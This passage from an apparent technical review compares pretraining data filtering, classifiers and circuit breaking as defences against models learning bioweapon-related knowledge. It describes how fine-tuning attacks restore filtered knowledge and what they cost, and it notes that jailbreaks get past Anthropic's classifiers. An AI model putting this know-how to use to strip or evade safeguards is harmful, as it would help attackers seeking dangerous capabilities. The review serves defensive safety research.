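Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and filtering clearly withstood this better than circuit breaking did. In the main attack, the team fine-tuned each model on the unwanted WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the WMDP questions come from those papers. The circuit-broken models soon returned to the level of the unfiltered model. The filtered models also improved, but they ended below the unfiltered model's original score.

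In the earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, the longest attack on models of at least 1 billion parameters ran for 3,000 steps, and most were far shorter. The team describes its own result as resistance rather than robustness. They count a filter as resistant if the attacked model still scores below the unfiltered one, and they do not expect the filter to withstand unlimited training on good data.

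Fine-tuning can also remove a safeguard by accident. Deep Ignorance fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, as a company might fine-tune a model on its own harmless documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change. This matters for open models because many users fine-tune them for legitimate reasons and then share the results.

It is less clear how much protection 305 million tokens provides against a determined attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that one full attack of this kind takes about 10 hours on an H200 processor and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier, since someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle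 and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect, but nobody has measured how the effort of assembling such a dataset relates to the damage it could do.

The team also fine-tuned on 80,000 removed documents that its classifier had scored highly, instead of on the WMDP papers. With the same number of tokens, these documents restored less knowledge than the papers did, especially on the cloze test. An attacker who collected web text on the subject would therefore make slower progress than one with texts selected by experts. O'Brien and colleagues add that the difference would probably shrink if the attacker had everything the filter removed.

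Other researchers have since used the released models to study more closely how the knowledge comes back. *Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, fine-tuned the model with the strong filter on 130 million tokens, most of them from WMDP papers. It then estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on the robust questions. Leaving out the most influential 10% of tokens and retraining raised the model's error measure by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. A small share of the text therefore accounts for much of the recovered performance, which is one argument for filtering single tokens instead of whole documents.

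In another outside test, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter on 1,172 examples for 293 steps. The unfiltered model reached 60% accuracy on the training examples after a median of 125 steps, and the filtered model after 150. This difference is small, though learning to answer the training examples is easier than learning the subject. Before fine-tuning, the researchers also rewrote the unfiltered model's weights in a form that should leave its answers unchanged. It then took 225 steps to reach 60%, longer than the filtered model, even though no information had been removed. A similar change to the filtered model raised its final score on unseen questions by 8.7 points. Slow recovery is therefore weak evidence of missing knowledge unless researchers try several kinds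 of attack.

Filtering may also be less durable than some other interventions during pretraining. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a proxy domain and actively suppressed medical knowledge while the model trained. This suppression took substantially more fine-tuning to undo than filtering or a form of unlearning did, and it had little effect on the model's general performance.

### Open-book tests

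A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. To test this, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of WMDP papers. Each question was supposed to be hard for a non-expert who had not seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. The team then tested the models with the abstract in the prompt (open-book) and without it (closed-book).

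The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but did almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test, as one would expect if the filter had removed knowledge of the subject but left reading comprehension intact. The open-book prompt always contains the right abstract and nothing misleading, so a model searching the web would have a harder task.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at the open-book questions, because it disrupts how they process the subject, regardless of where the information comes from. But fine-tuning can remove circuit breaking, and it also restores some of the missing knowledge. When the team fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

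O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because anyone who can give it a search tool can use the tool directly. That is reasonable for a chatbot that finds and repeats a passage, but weaker for a system that can read hundreds of papers, combine what they contain and plan the next steps, since most people could not do that with a search engine alone.

The same result can be useful for a closed model. A provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use biology only when a trusted user, such as a vaccine researcher, needs it.

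### A failed attempt to add false documents

Deep Ignorance also tested whether adding false information would make a model even harder to misuse than removing true information alone. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce two altered versions of the WMDP papers. One contained errors in advanced details but looked plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced much of the content with unrelated terms from high-school cell biology, which made it close to nonsense. The team added these documents to the mid-training data of models trained with the strong filter.

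The false documents slightly slowed the models' recovery during fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. The documents did not help against other attacks, and they often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues because an earlier experiment at Anthropic had changed a model's beliefs with artificial documents.

Deep Ignorance suggests two reasons. Text that sounds like biology, even if it is wrong, may have made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and so better at picking out likely answers. Claude also altered each paper separately, so the errors differed between papers and the models had no consistent false account to learn. A better-designed set of documents might work, but it would have to be consistent across thousands of texts and would need a test on which familiarity with vocabulary alone can't raise scores.

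### Two measures of cost

Deep Ignorance gives two measures of the computing used for filtering, and they appear to conflict. According to the main text, filtering used 0.83% as much computing as training a model. According to a footnote, it took about 1.5 days on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. Training one model took about 15,632 processor-hours, so filtering used about 18% as much processor time as training.

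The first figure counts arithmetic operations. It refers to the two-stage filter applied throughout and, as an appendix makes clear, includes the work of building the filter:

| Task | Operations, as a share of training |
|---|---|
| Generating rewritten documents with Llama | 0.42% |
| Labelling web pages with Llama | 0.14% |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% |
| Running the classifier on pretraining data | 0.22% |
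| Running the classifier on mid-training data | 0.02% |

Running the classifier thus accounts for only about 0.25%. At the speed the processors reached in training, that many operations would have taken 38 processor-hours instead of 2,880, so the processors must have spent most of the 1.5 days doing very little arithmetic. The study does not explain why. Likely reasons are that searching for keywords and loading documents take time but add nothing to the operation count, and that a small classifier rarely keeps a large processor busy.

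A developer planning a budget should therefore focus more on processor time, because that is what it has to rent. The 18% could probably fall a lot with better software, for example if the keyword search ran on cheaper machines first. It would also fall for a larger model, because the processor time needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the number of parameters. With ten times as many parameters and the same text, training would take roughly ten times as much processor time, and filtering would take about 2% as much as training.

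Testing whether a filter works takes more computing than running it. Each additional version the team wanted to compare at full length required another training run, which used more than five times the processor time of the filtering job. The computing contract for all of the study's pretraining runs cost $476,000.

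## Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge and why it chose other safeguards

Anthropic published a filtering experiment in the same month as Deep Ignorance. Chen and colleagues reported that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from training data reduced models' knowledge of the subject and left their other capabilities about the same. Anthropic nevertheless relies mainly on other safeguards for its released models, and the experiment's results help to explain why.

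### Five kinds of classifier

Chen and colleagues compared five ways of scoring a document, which differ greatly in how much compute they need. Anthropic built the two most accurate ones around a written set of rules about what counts as harmful, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a related system that uses a constitution to screen conversations. That system's constitution divides uses of a model into prohibited uses, uses that are relevant to the threat but could be legitimate, and clearly permissible uses. Anthropic generates artificial examples of each type and fine-tunes a classifier on them.

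The fine-tuned classifier was a small language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text. The prompted classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that needed no such training. The team gave it the constitution and asked it to flag any document that violated the rules. They also tried a second version of the constitution that focused on a different aspect of CBRN.

A third method, holdout loss, compares how well two models predict the same document. One is an ordinary model and the other, which the team called a canary, specialises in harmful CBRN text. If the canary has a much lower perplexity on a document, meaning that it predicts the text much better, the document probably resembles the canary's harmful examples. One simple way to express this is:

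score = log(perplexity of the ordinary model) − log(perplexity of the canary)

If the ordinary model has a perplexity of 20 on a document and the canary has 10, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. On a cake recipe both might have a perplexity of 8, which gives a score of 0. The ordinary model is needed as a baseline because some texts, such as recipes, are easy for any model to predict. The team made one canary by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents and another by putting such documents in the prompt of a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Holdout loss requires examples of harm but no written definition of it. However, it takes a lot of compute because the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

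The team also trained a fastText classifier, the same kind of tool that DataComp-LM used to judge quality. It judges a document by its pairs of neighbouring words, and takes orders of magnitude less compute to run than even the small language model. The method that needed the least compute was a list of names that call for extra caution, such as those of particular substances. A program measured how densely these names occurred in each document. The list was designed to cover only some kinds of harm, so the team did not give it an F1 score.

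### A test made of artificial documents

Chen and colleagues compared the classifiers on synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a helpful-only version of the same model wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

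These documents are much tidier than web text. Each one answers an exam question, and the harmful and harmless documents come from separate question sets. A real collection contains papers, forum threads, news reports and badly extracted pages, many of which mention a dangerous subject only in passing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have had an advantage as a judge because it had written the documents.

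The team later used WMDP and MMLU questions to test the trained models as well. The classifier scores and model scores therefore both depend on what WMDP counts as harmful, and a filter that did well on both could still miss dangerous text unlike anything in WMDP. WMDP has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons, so the experiment provides little evidence about two of the four CBRN subjects.

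### How the best classifier made the filter worse

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole pretraining collection would have cost too much, so the team scanned everything with the small fine-tuned classifier and tested three filters based on it. The first used that classifier alone. The second also used the list of names to flag documents. The third added the prompted classifier as a second step, presumably to check the documents flagged in the first step.

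The list of names did not consistently improve the filter, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names. The second step made the filter much less effective. Models trained with the two-step filter scored slightly higher on the WMDP questions than models trained with no filter, even though the added classifier had the best F1 score.

If the second step did check only flagged documents, it could return documents to the training data but never remove any that the first step had missed. It would restore harmless text, but also any harmful text it wrongly approved. Those errors can explain why the filter stopped working, but not why scores rose above those of the unfiltered model. The rise was small and may be noise.

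Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones for the F1 scores to carry over. They add that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples. DataComp-LM provides some support for the second explanation, since its small trained classifier also selected better text than a language model prompted to judge it.

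A small difference in F1 on artificial text is therefore a poor reason to choose one filter over another. The difference here was 0.02, and the order reversed once the team trained models on the filtered data. Labelled samples of the real training data would give a better comparison. Chen and colleagues read some of the documents their filter flagged and found that they contained the kind of information they wanted to remove. This is a useful check on precision but not on recall, because the harmful documents a filter misses are not among those it flags.

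### What a 33% reduction means

The team chose the fine-tuned classifier alone and measured its effect with paired runs. To give both models the same number of documents, they drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool. They then expressed each multiple-choice result as a share of the unfiltered model's score above guessing:

relative performance = (filtered accuracy − 25) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − 25)

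A value of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and a value of 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. On WMDP, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%, so:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

The reported 33% reduction is in the model's score above guessing. The filtered model's plain accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model's.

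Subtracting the guessing score is reasonable, but it makes the result look large when the unfiltered model knows little. If the unfiltered model had scored 75%, a 33% reduction would have been a drop of almost 17 points. The weak filter in Deep Ignorance achieved a 50% reduction on the robust questions by the same formula, from a higher starting score of 43.0%.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. Chen and colleagues give an error of 0.4 points for each accuracy score. If the two errors are independent, the error in relative performance is:

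0.67 × √((0.4 ÷ 5.8)² + (0.4 ÷ 8.7)²) ≈ 0.055

The reduction is thus about 33%, plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. If both scores were off by 0.4 points in the filter's favor, the true reduction would be 25%, and if both were off by that much in the other direction, it would be 41%. We can be much more certain that there was an effect than of its size, because the drop of 2.9 points is about five times its error of 0.57.

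Chen and colleagues do not explain what the 0.4 covers. For a score near 34% on a single pass through the 3,668 published WMDP questions, the usual sampling error would be about 0.8 points, so the 0.4 must come from some other calculation. If it leaves out the variation between training runs, the real uncertainty is larger. The result is also hard to compare with others because Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and do not report how much text the filter removed.

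### Choosing a threshold

For each filter, the team trained models at several thresholds and plotted performance on WMDP against performance on harmless subjects. A developer can see from the resulting curve how much useful capability a model would lose with each further reduction in dangerous knowledge.

The harmless tests covered prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU. For prose and code, the team measured perplexity and calculated relative performance as 2 − (filtered perplexity ÷ unfiltered perplexity). On every test, a value of 1 means no change. A value of 0.95 on prose means that perplexity rose by 5%, for example from 10 to 10.5, while the same value on MMLU means that the model lost 5% of its score above guessing.

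Filtering did not seem to reduce performance on four of the five harmless tests. On the fifth, mathematics, it lowered scores at some thresholds and raised them at others. This is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why the effect of removing weapons text would change direction between thresholds. The other curves may contain similar noise to a lesser extent.

The headline figure comes from a threshold of 0.939, at which none of the tests of harmless capabilities showed a significant drop. Picking the best of several noisy points tends to exaggerate a result, because the best point may look good partly by luck. Training a new pair of models at that threshold would have tested for this.

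Chen and colleagues left it to future work to examine whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt could restore the missing knowledge. They also suggested using influence functions instead of a classifier to find harmful documents. These functions estimate how much each training document contributes to a model's performance on a given test.

### Why Anthropic preferred other safeguards

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering could protect against jailbreaks and stolen weights. But he wrote that removing only text directly about weapons had relatively small effects, and that broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research might improve those results, but that doing so would probably require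 removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists.

Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training. He said Anthropic had also tried to filter this kind of data, but that filtering did not provide enough assurance. His conclusion applied to chemical and biological weapons, and he left open the possibility that filtering might suit subjects with few legitimate uses.

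The published experiment is consistent with the first of these claims, because a 2.9-point drop is small in absolute terms. The claims about broader filtering are harder to assess because Anthropic has not published the results behind them.

Anthropic prefers to monitor requests and answers with classifiers, which it can correct quickly. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one or two hours, although deployment may take days. In one test, training on variations of known jailbreaks reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The same training also raised the share of harmless questions blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

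Anthropic can also switch the classifiers off for particular customers. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), in February of that year one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users were exempt, not counting those on a separate service for the US government. If Anthropic had filtered the training data instead, these customers would need a different model.

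However, classifiers only work when they are running. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A training-data filter can't be left off by mistake after training, because it has already shaped the model's weights. Attackers also find ways past the classifiers. In February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public jailbreak that worked across the whole subject, but said that fixing the ones found through its reward programme and outside testers had taken longer than it had hoped.

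Like filtering, classifiers can hinder science. Anthropic had not extended its strong classifiers to every use that might help someone develop a novel weapon, and warned that doing so could seriously hold back beneficial research. Exemptions can reduce that harm, but only for people who apply and pass vetting.

### Do tools make filtering pointless?

The argument about tools is the most serious objection to filtering, because it applies even to a perfect filter. A model with no dangerous knowledge could still search the web for it. To stop the model from finding and using that information, the developer needs either a monitor or a model that reliably declines to look. The argument is that a developer who has either safeguard working no longer needs the filter.

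The argument's weak point is its assumption that the other safeguard works. A monitor will miss some attacks, and a model with published weights has no monitor. A filter can still help in both cases, especially when the information is hard to find or the model can't access the web.

How much protection is left depends on whether a model helps an attacker mainly through what it knows or through its ability to read, combine and plan. In a trial reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, although every participant made critical errors. The model clearly helped, but the trial can't separate what Opus 4 knew from its skill in finding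 and using information, and a filter aims to remove only the knowledge.

A capable model might also work out missing facts from the general science it still knows, which would make filtering less effective as models improve. This is a conjecture, and Wei's account includes no evidence on how the effect changes with model size.

### O'Brien's questions and his proposal for two models

Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but thought it left out too much to count strongly against filtering. He asked how the loss of dangerous knowledge compared with the loss of related, useful knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple list of terms or a filter with several stages. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or required a model to carry out long tasks, and whether the company had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler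 ones.

He also asked whether Anthropic had tried to repair the damage, either with replacement documents like those in Deep Ignorance or by training the finished model further on safe material. O'Brien said that in his own project the replacements made up for most of the loss in harmless knowledge. Chen and colleagues also replaced what they removed, but with text from a larger filtered pool, and they did not mention favouring biology. Without such compensation, a broad filter might appear to cause a greater loss of harmless knowledge than it has to.

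O'Brien also proposed a way to avoid some of the trade-off. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and split it into two versions after mid-training. The general version would go through normal post-training and serve more than 99% of users. He suggested that it could still contain enough knowledge for a first-year doctoral student. The developer would first train the other version further on the removed text and other sensitive material, then offer it only to registered users, such as biologists.

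This would protect the public version even if its classifiers failed, but the developer would have to post-train and maintain two models, and guard the second especially well. It is also unclear how closely the second version could match a model trained on unfiltered data. In Deep Ignorance, training on 305 million tokens of expert text did not raise the filtered models to the unfiltered model's original score, so late training would probably have to be much longer. Other researchers have tried to build both versions into a single model with removable parts.

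Anthropic already divides access in a similar way, but without separate training. Its *Claude Fable 5* describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations with the same weights. Fable 5 is generally available and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while vetted partners get Mythos 5. This is cheaper than O'Brien's proposal, but someone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards reaches the full model.

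### What Anthropic has disclosed about its own use of filtering

In the discussion that followed Wei's account, one participant claimed that Anthropic had already filtered weapons text from Claude Opus 4's training data, although the account might suggest that the company does not filter such text at all. The participant said Anthropic hoped to keep the model below the level of ability at which company policy requires stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

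The company's documents from the time do not settle whether this is true. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic mentions several methods of cleaning and filtering the training data for Opus 4, "including deduplication and classification". "Classification" could mean a classifier for weapons text or an ordinary quality classifier.

The test results are equally inconclusive. Opus 4 did much better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on long virology tasks, but not on 33 questions about biological weapons, where it beat experts on 17 and Sonnet 3.7 beat them on 18. A partial filter could produce this pattern, but so could chance, because the two models' scores on the questions differ by only one and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Anthropic also gave its models search and research tools in knowledge tests, which would have hidden some of a filter's effect.

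The participant was right that Opus 4 was not clearly below the ASL-3 level. In the weapons-planning trial, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the limit of acceptable risk. It decided the result was too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them as a precaution.

The clearest confirmation that Anthropic has filtered a released model's training data came in February 2026. Below a table of biology results for Claude Opus 4.6, which includes one result from Opus 4.5, Anthropic noted that capabilities were "somewhat hampered by our deliberate removal of some training data", which was meant to reduce dangerous abilities. It did not specify what it had removed, at which stage of training, or how much difference this made. It also thought a sophisticated attacker with the weights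 could plausibly undo the effect by fine-tuning. The note establishes that Anthropic used some filtering by the time of these models, but not that it filtered Opus 4's training data.

This is compatible with Wei's account if Anthropic treats filtering as a minor addition. The same report lists the safeguards Anthropic relies on to prevent misuse of its ASL-3 models for known chemical and biological weapons, including real-time classifiers, vetted access and protection of the weights. The visible part of the list does not include filtering, though Anthropic withheld one item for public safety.

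Later descriptions of training data are no more specific. Anthropic again refers to "deduplication and classification" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and its description of Claude Sonnet 5.5 also mentions several cleaning and filtering methods. The Claude Opus 5 system card describes the model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", but this does not mean that Anthropic removed cyber material from the ordinary text the model learned from.

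Anthropic's risk assessments roughly indicate how much dangerous capability its models still have. The company treats both Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not as having crossed its threshold for novel ones. It called the judgement about novel weapons much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and believed that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic did filter weapons text from that model's training data, the model still needed strong safeguards.

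## Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents

Deep Ignorance and Anthropic's experiment both kept or dropped whole documents. That works for a page entirely about a dangerous subject, but many useful documents contain only a few unwanted lines. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead. They used medicine as a proxy domain because even small models learn some of it and it is closely related to biology, which a precise filter should leave alone.

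Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, have no medical tokens. In another 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. The remaining 40% contain a little medical text but are mostly about something else. A document filter must either discard all the harmless text in these documents or leave the medical text in. Even in the 18% of documents that Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked as medical, only half of the tokens were medical, so removing those documents would also discard a lot of non-medical text.

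### Loss masking and token removal

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Rathi and Radford tested two ways of keeping unwanted tokens out of this process.

Loss masking leaves the text unchanged but ignores the model's errors on unwanted tokens:

loss = sum over all tokens of *m* × (−log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and *m* is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other. Token removal also sets *m* to 0, but first replaces each unwanted token with a hidden marker, so the model never receives the original. The table applies both methods to an invented sentence, with each square representing one marker.

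| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | The ferry crew gave the passenger aspirin for chest pain before docking in Oslo. | Every word |
| Loss masking | The ferry crew gave the passenger aspirin for chest pain before docking in Oslo. | Every word except "aspirin for chest pain" |
| Token removal | The ferry crew gave the passenger ■ ■ ■ ■ before docking in Oslo. | Every word except those behind the markers |

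With loss masking, the words about aspirin are still in the model's context when it predicts "before docking in Oslo", so it can learn a little about how medical words relate to the surrounding text. Token removal prevents this but gives the model less context for predicting the harmless words. Deleting the four words without leaving markers would be worse, because the model would learn from broken sentences such as "gave the passenger before docking".

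Neither method saves computing. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026), a study of the small helper models that speed up text generation, reports that masking tokens gave no meaningful gain in training speed, because the program still has to process the full sequence. A developer who masks 20% of tokens therefore uses computing on text that the model learns little from. With a document filter, the developer could use that computing for replacement data.

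### How to label single tokens

Labelled tokens are harder to find than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford got theirs from the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, most of which have no particular meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "features" out of thousands, losing as little information as possible. Because only a few features are active at a time, people can often tell what each one responds to. For example, one feature in Gemma responds to health information in general, and another to research on a particular drug.

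The labelling had three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each of about 16,000 features in one layer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical. After discarding descriptions that fitted their features poorly, the team had 600 medical features.
2. A program labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations more active than average. Requiring two features made the labels less dependent on any one description being right.
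3. The program extended the label to neighbouring tokens if at least one medical feature was active on them, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified.

In the invented sentence, "aspirin" and "pain" might qualify in the second step, and "for" and "chest" in the third. The third step matters because the whole of a phrase such as "insert the catheter" carries medical knowledge, not just the last word.

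Rathi and Radford labelled only a sample this way and trained a smaller classifier to reproduce the labels, as the FineWeb team had done with Llama's ratings. The sample had 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic. They drew 8.2 million training tokens from it, half of them medical.

The text after the word "virus" may determine whether it is a medical or a computer security term, but an ordinary language model interprets each word using only the text before it. The team therefore trained two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. They then fitted a linear probe, which scores each token using a weighted sum of both models' internal activity.

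The first pair, with 61 million parameters in each model, had an F1 score of 0.830. ModernBERT-large, the type of classifier used in Deep Ignorance, scored 0.794 on the same data with 395 million parameters. Training the pair on more medical papers and enlarging each model to 224 million parameters raised the score to 0.856. The enlarged pair scored 0.894 on a separate test set of web pages. All the scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which are imperfect. The final classifier disagreed with those labels on 11% of tokens.

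By a rough calculation, running this classifier would add about 8% to the computation needed to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. The classifier's two models, with 224 million parameters each, would therefore need about 0.9 billion operations per token, compared with 10.9 billion for training the larger model. For a model that uses 104 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K3 does, filtering would add about 0.14%. These figures leave out the labelling and the training of the classifier, which a developer does only once per subject. They may also understate the processor time, as Deep Ignorance showed.

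### Token filtering against document filtering

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. They varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of tokens, and compared each model's loss on medical text with its loss on other text. At every threshold, token filtering increased loss on other text less than document filtering did for the same increase in loss on medical text.

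After some training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering lowered scores on MedQA-USMLE and the medical parts of MMLU further than document filtering did. It also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other subjects.

The team also asked the models ordinary health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers up to 20 times less common, and document filtering had a smaller effect. Many of the wrong answers were fluent. One answer about how to tell a cold from Covid described a cold as a lack of heat, and an answer about botulism attributed it to bullying and social media. Filtering removed the knowledge, but a developer would still need to train the models to decline questions they can't answer.

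*DETER* is the closest thing to an independent replication, using the same proxy domain and dataset with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. It confirms that token filtering damages medical knowledge more than document filtering does, but offers less support for the claim that token filtering is more precise. The researchers measured each model's error in predicting the correct answers to exam questions and compared it with an unfiltered model's. At the largest size, document filtering raised this error by 1.27 in medicine and 0.44 in biology, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. With either method, the increase was about three times as large in medicine as in biology, and the ratios at smaller sizes were also similar.

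In that test, token filtering behaved like a stricter filter rather than a more selective one. But the figures compare only one threshold for each method at each size, and a proper comparison would adjust the document filter until it reduced performance in medicine as much as token filtering did. The biology questions also come from a small part of MMLU. The result is a reason to repeat Rathi and Radford's comparison of thresholds with another team's classifier, but it does not refute their comparison.

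### Measuring the effect in compute

A loss of 3.0 on medical text is hard to interpret as a measure of how much medicine a model knows. Rathi and Radford therefore asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The effective compute slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by that amount.

The calculation starts with several unfiltered models of different sizes. As training compute *C* grows, their loss on medical text falls roughly along a power law:

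*L* = *a* × *C*^(−α)

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. The researchers find the filtered model's loss on the line and read off the compute that an unfiltered model would have needed. If both models train with the same compute, the slowdown is:

slowdown = (filtered loss ÷ unfiltered loss)^(1/α)

Suppose *a* is 24 and α is 0.05. An unfiltered model trained with 10²⁰ operations then has a medical loss of 24 × (10²⁰)^(−0.05) = 2.4. If a filtered model trained with the same compute has a loss of 3.0, the slowdown is (3.0 ÷ 2.4)²⁰, or about 87. An unfiltered model could have reached a loss of 3.0 with about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ operations.

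Because α is small, a modest difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. If the filtered loss in this example were 3.6 instead of 3.0, the slowdown would be about 3,300 instead of 87. A slowdown of 3,300 does not mean that the model has 3,300 times less medical knowledge or that an attacker would need 3,300 times as much effort.

For their largest models, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown by a factor of about 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering. If developers train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. These slowdowns then mean that the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 22 million.

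The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 appears to depend on extending the line beyond the sizes the team measured. A small error in the line's slope would change that figure considerably. The ranking of the two methods is much less doubtful because the gap between them is so large.

### Why the slowdown grows with size

The slowdown was larger for larger models, because filtered models improved at medicine more slowly with size than unfiltered models did. If the filtered models' loss falls with an exponent β smaller than α, the formula above implies that the slowdown grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − β/α). For example, if β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

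This is the basis for Rathi and Radford's claim that filtering becomes more effective with scale, which compares filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. The filtered models still get better at medicine as they grow, so a very large one might know more than a small unfiltered one. A developer who wants to keep a model below a particular level of danger should therefore look at the filtered model's performance as well as the slowdown.

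The benefit also depends on starting early. In models with up to 521 million parameters, loss masking was about ten times less effective when it began only after the first 40% of training. A developer who filtered only the mid-training text, which comes near the end of training, would probably lose most of the effect.

Rathi and Radford think this could help developers offer two versions of a model, as O'Brien proposed. Because filtering early in training has most of the effect, they expect a developer could add the missing subject back for trusted users without retraining from scratch, although doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. But their experiment varied only when filtering began, and did not test how well a model learns the subject when the missing text is added late in training.

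### How much do labelling errors matter?

To find out how accurate the labels need to be, the team deliberately flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random. If a classifier is right with probability *a* and a share *r* of its decisions are flipped, the new error rate is:

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

If a classifier is 89% accurate, flipping one in ten of its decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective at first, but further errors mattered less once there were already many. A small improvement to a good classifier may therefore help more than an equal improvement to a poor one.

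Random errors only partly resemble those of a real classifier, which tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. It might miss nearly every text on one branch of medicine while catching the rest. The model could then learn that branch quite well, even if the overall error rate was low.

A developer can partly compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it filters out more, because a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining data. In tests on models with up to 521 million parameters, the trade-off from stricter filters improved as models grew. However, stricter filters also made models worse overall at every size, which a company competing on general ability would be reluctant to accept.

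Rougher labels also worked fairly well. The team had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, gave every token the label of the text around it, and trained token classifiers on the result. These filters were only slightly less effective. In another test, the 224-million-parameter classifier became more accurate than the much weaker classifier whose labels it was trained on. Document classifiers trained in the same way were worse than the classifiers that had labeled their data. For subjects in which no autoencoder has suitable features, a developer could therefore start with ordinary document labels.

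### Restoring the missing knowledge

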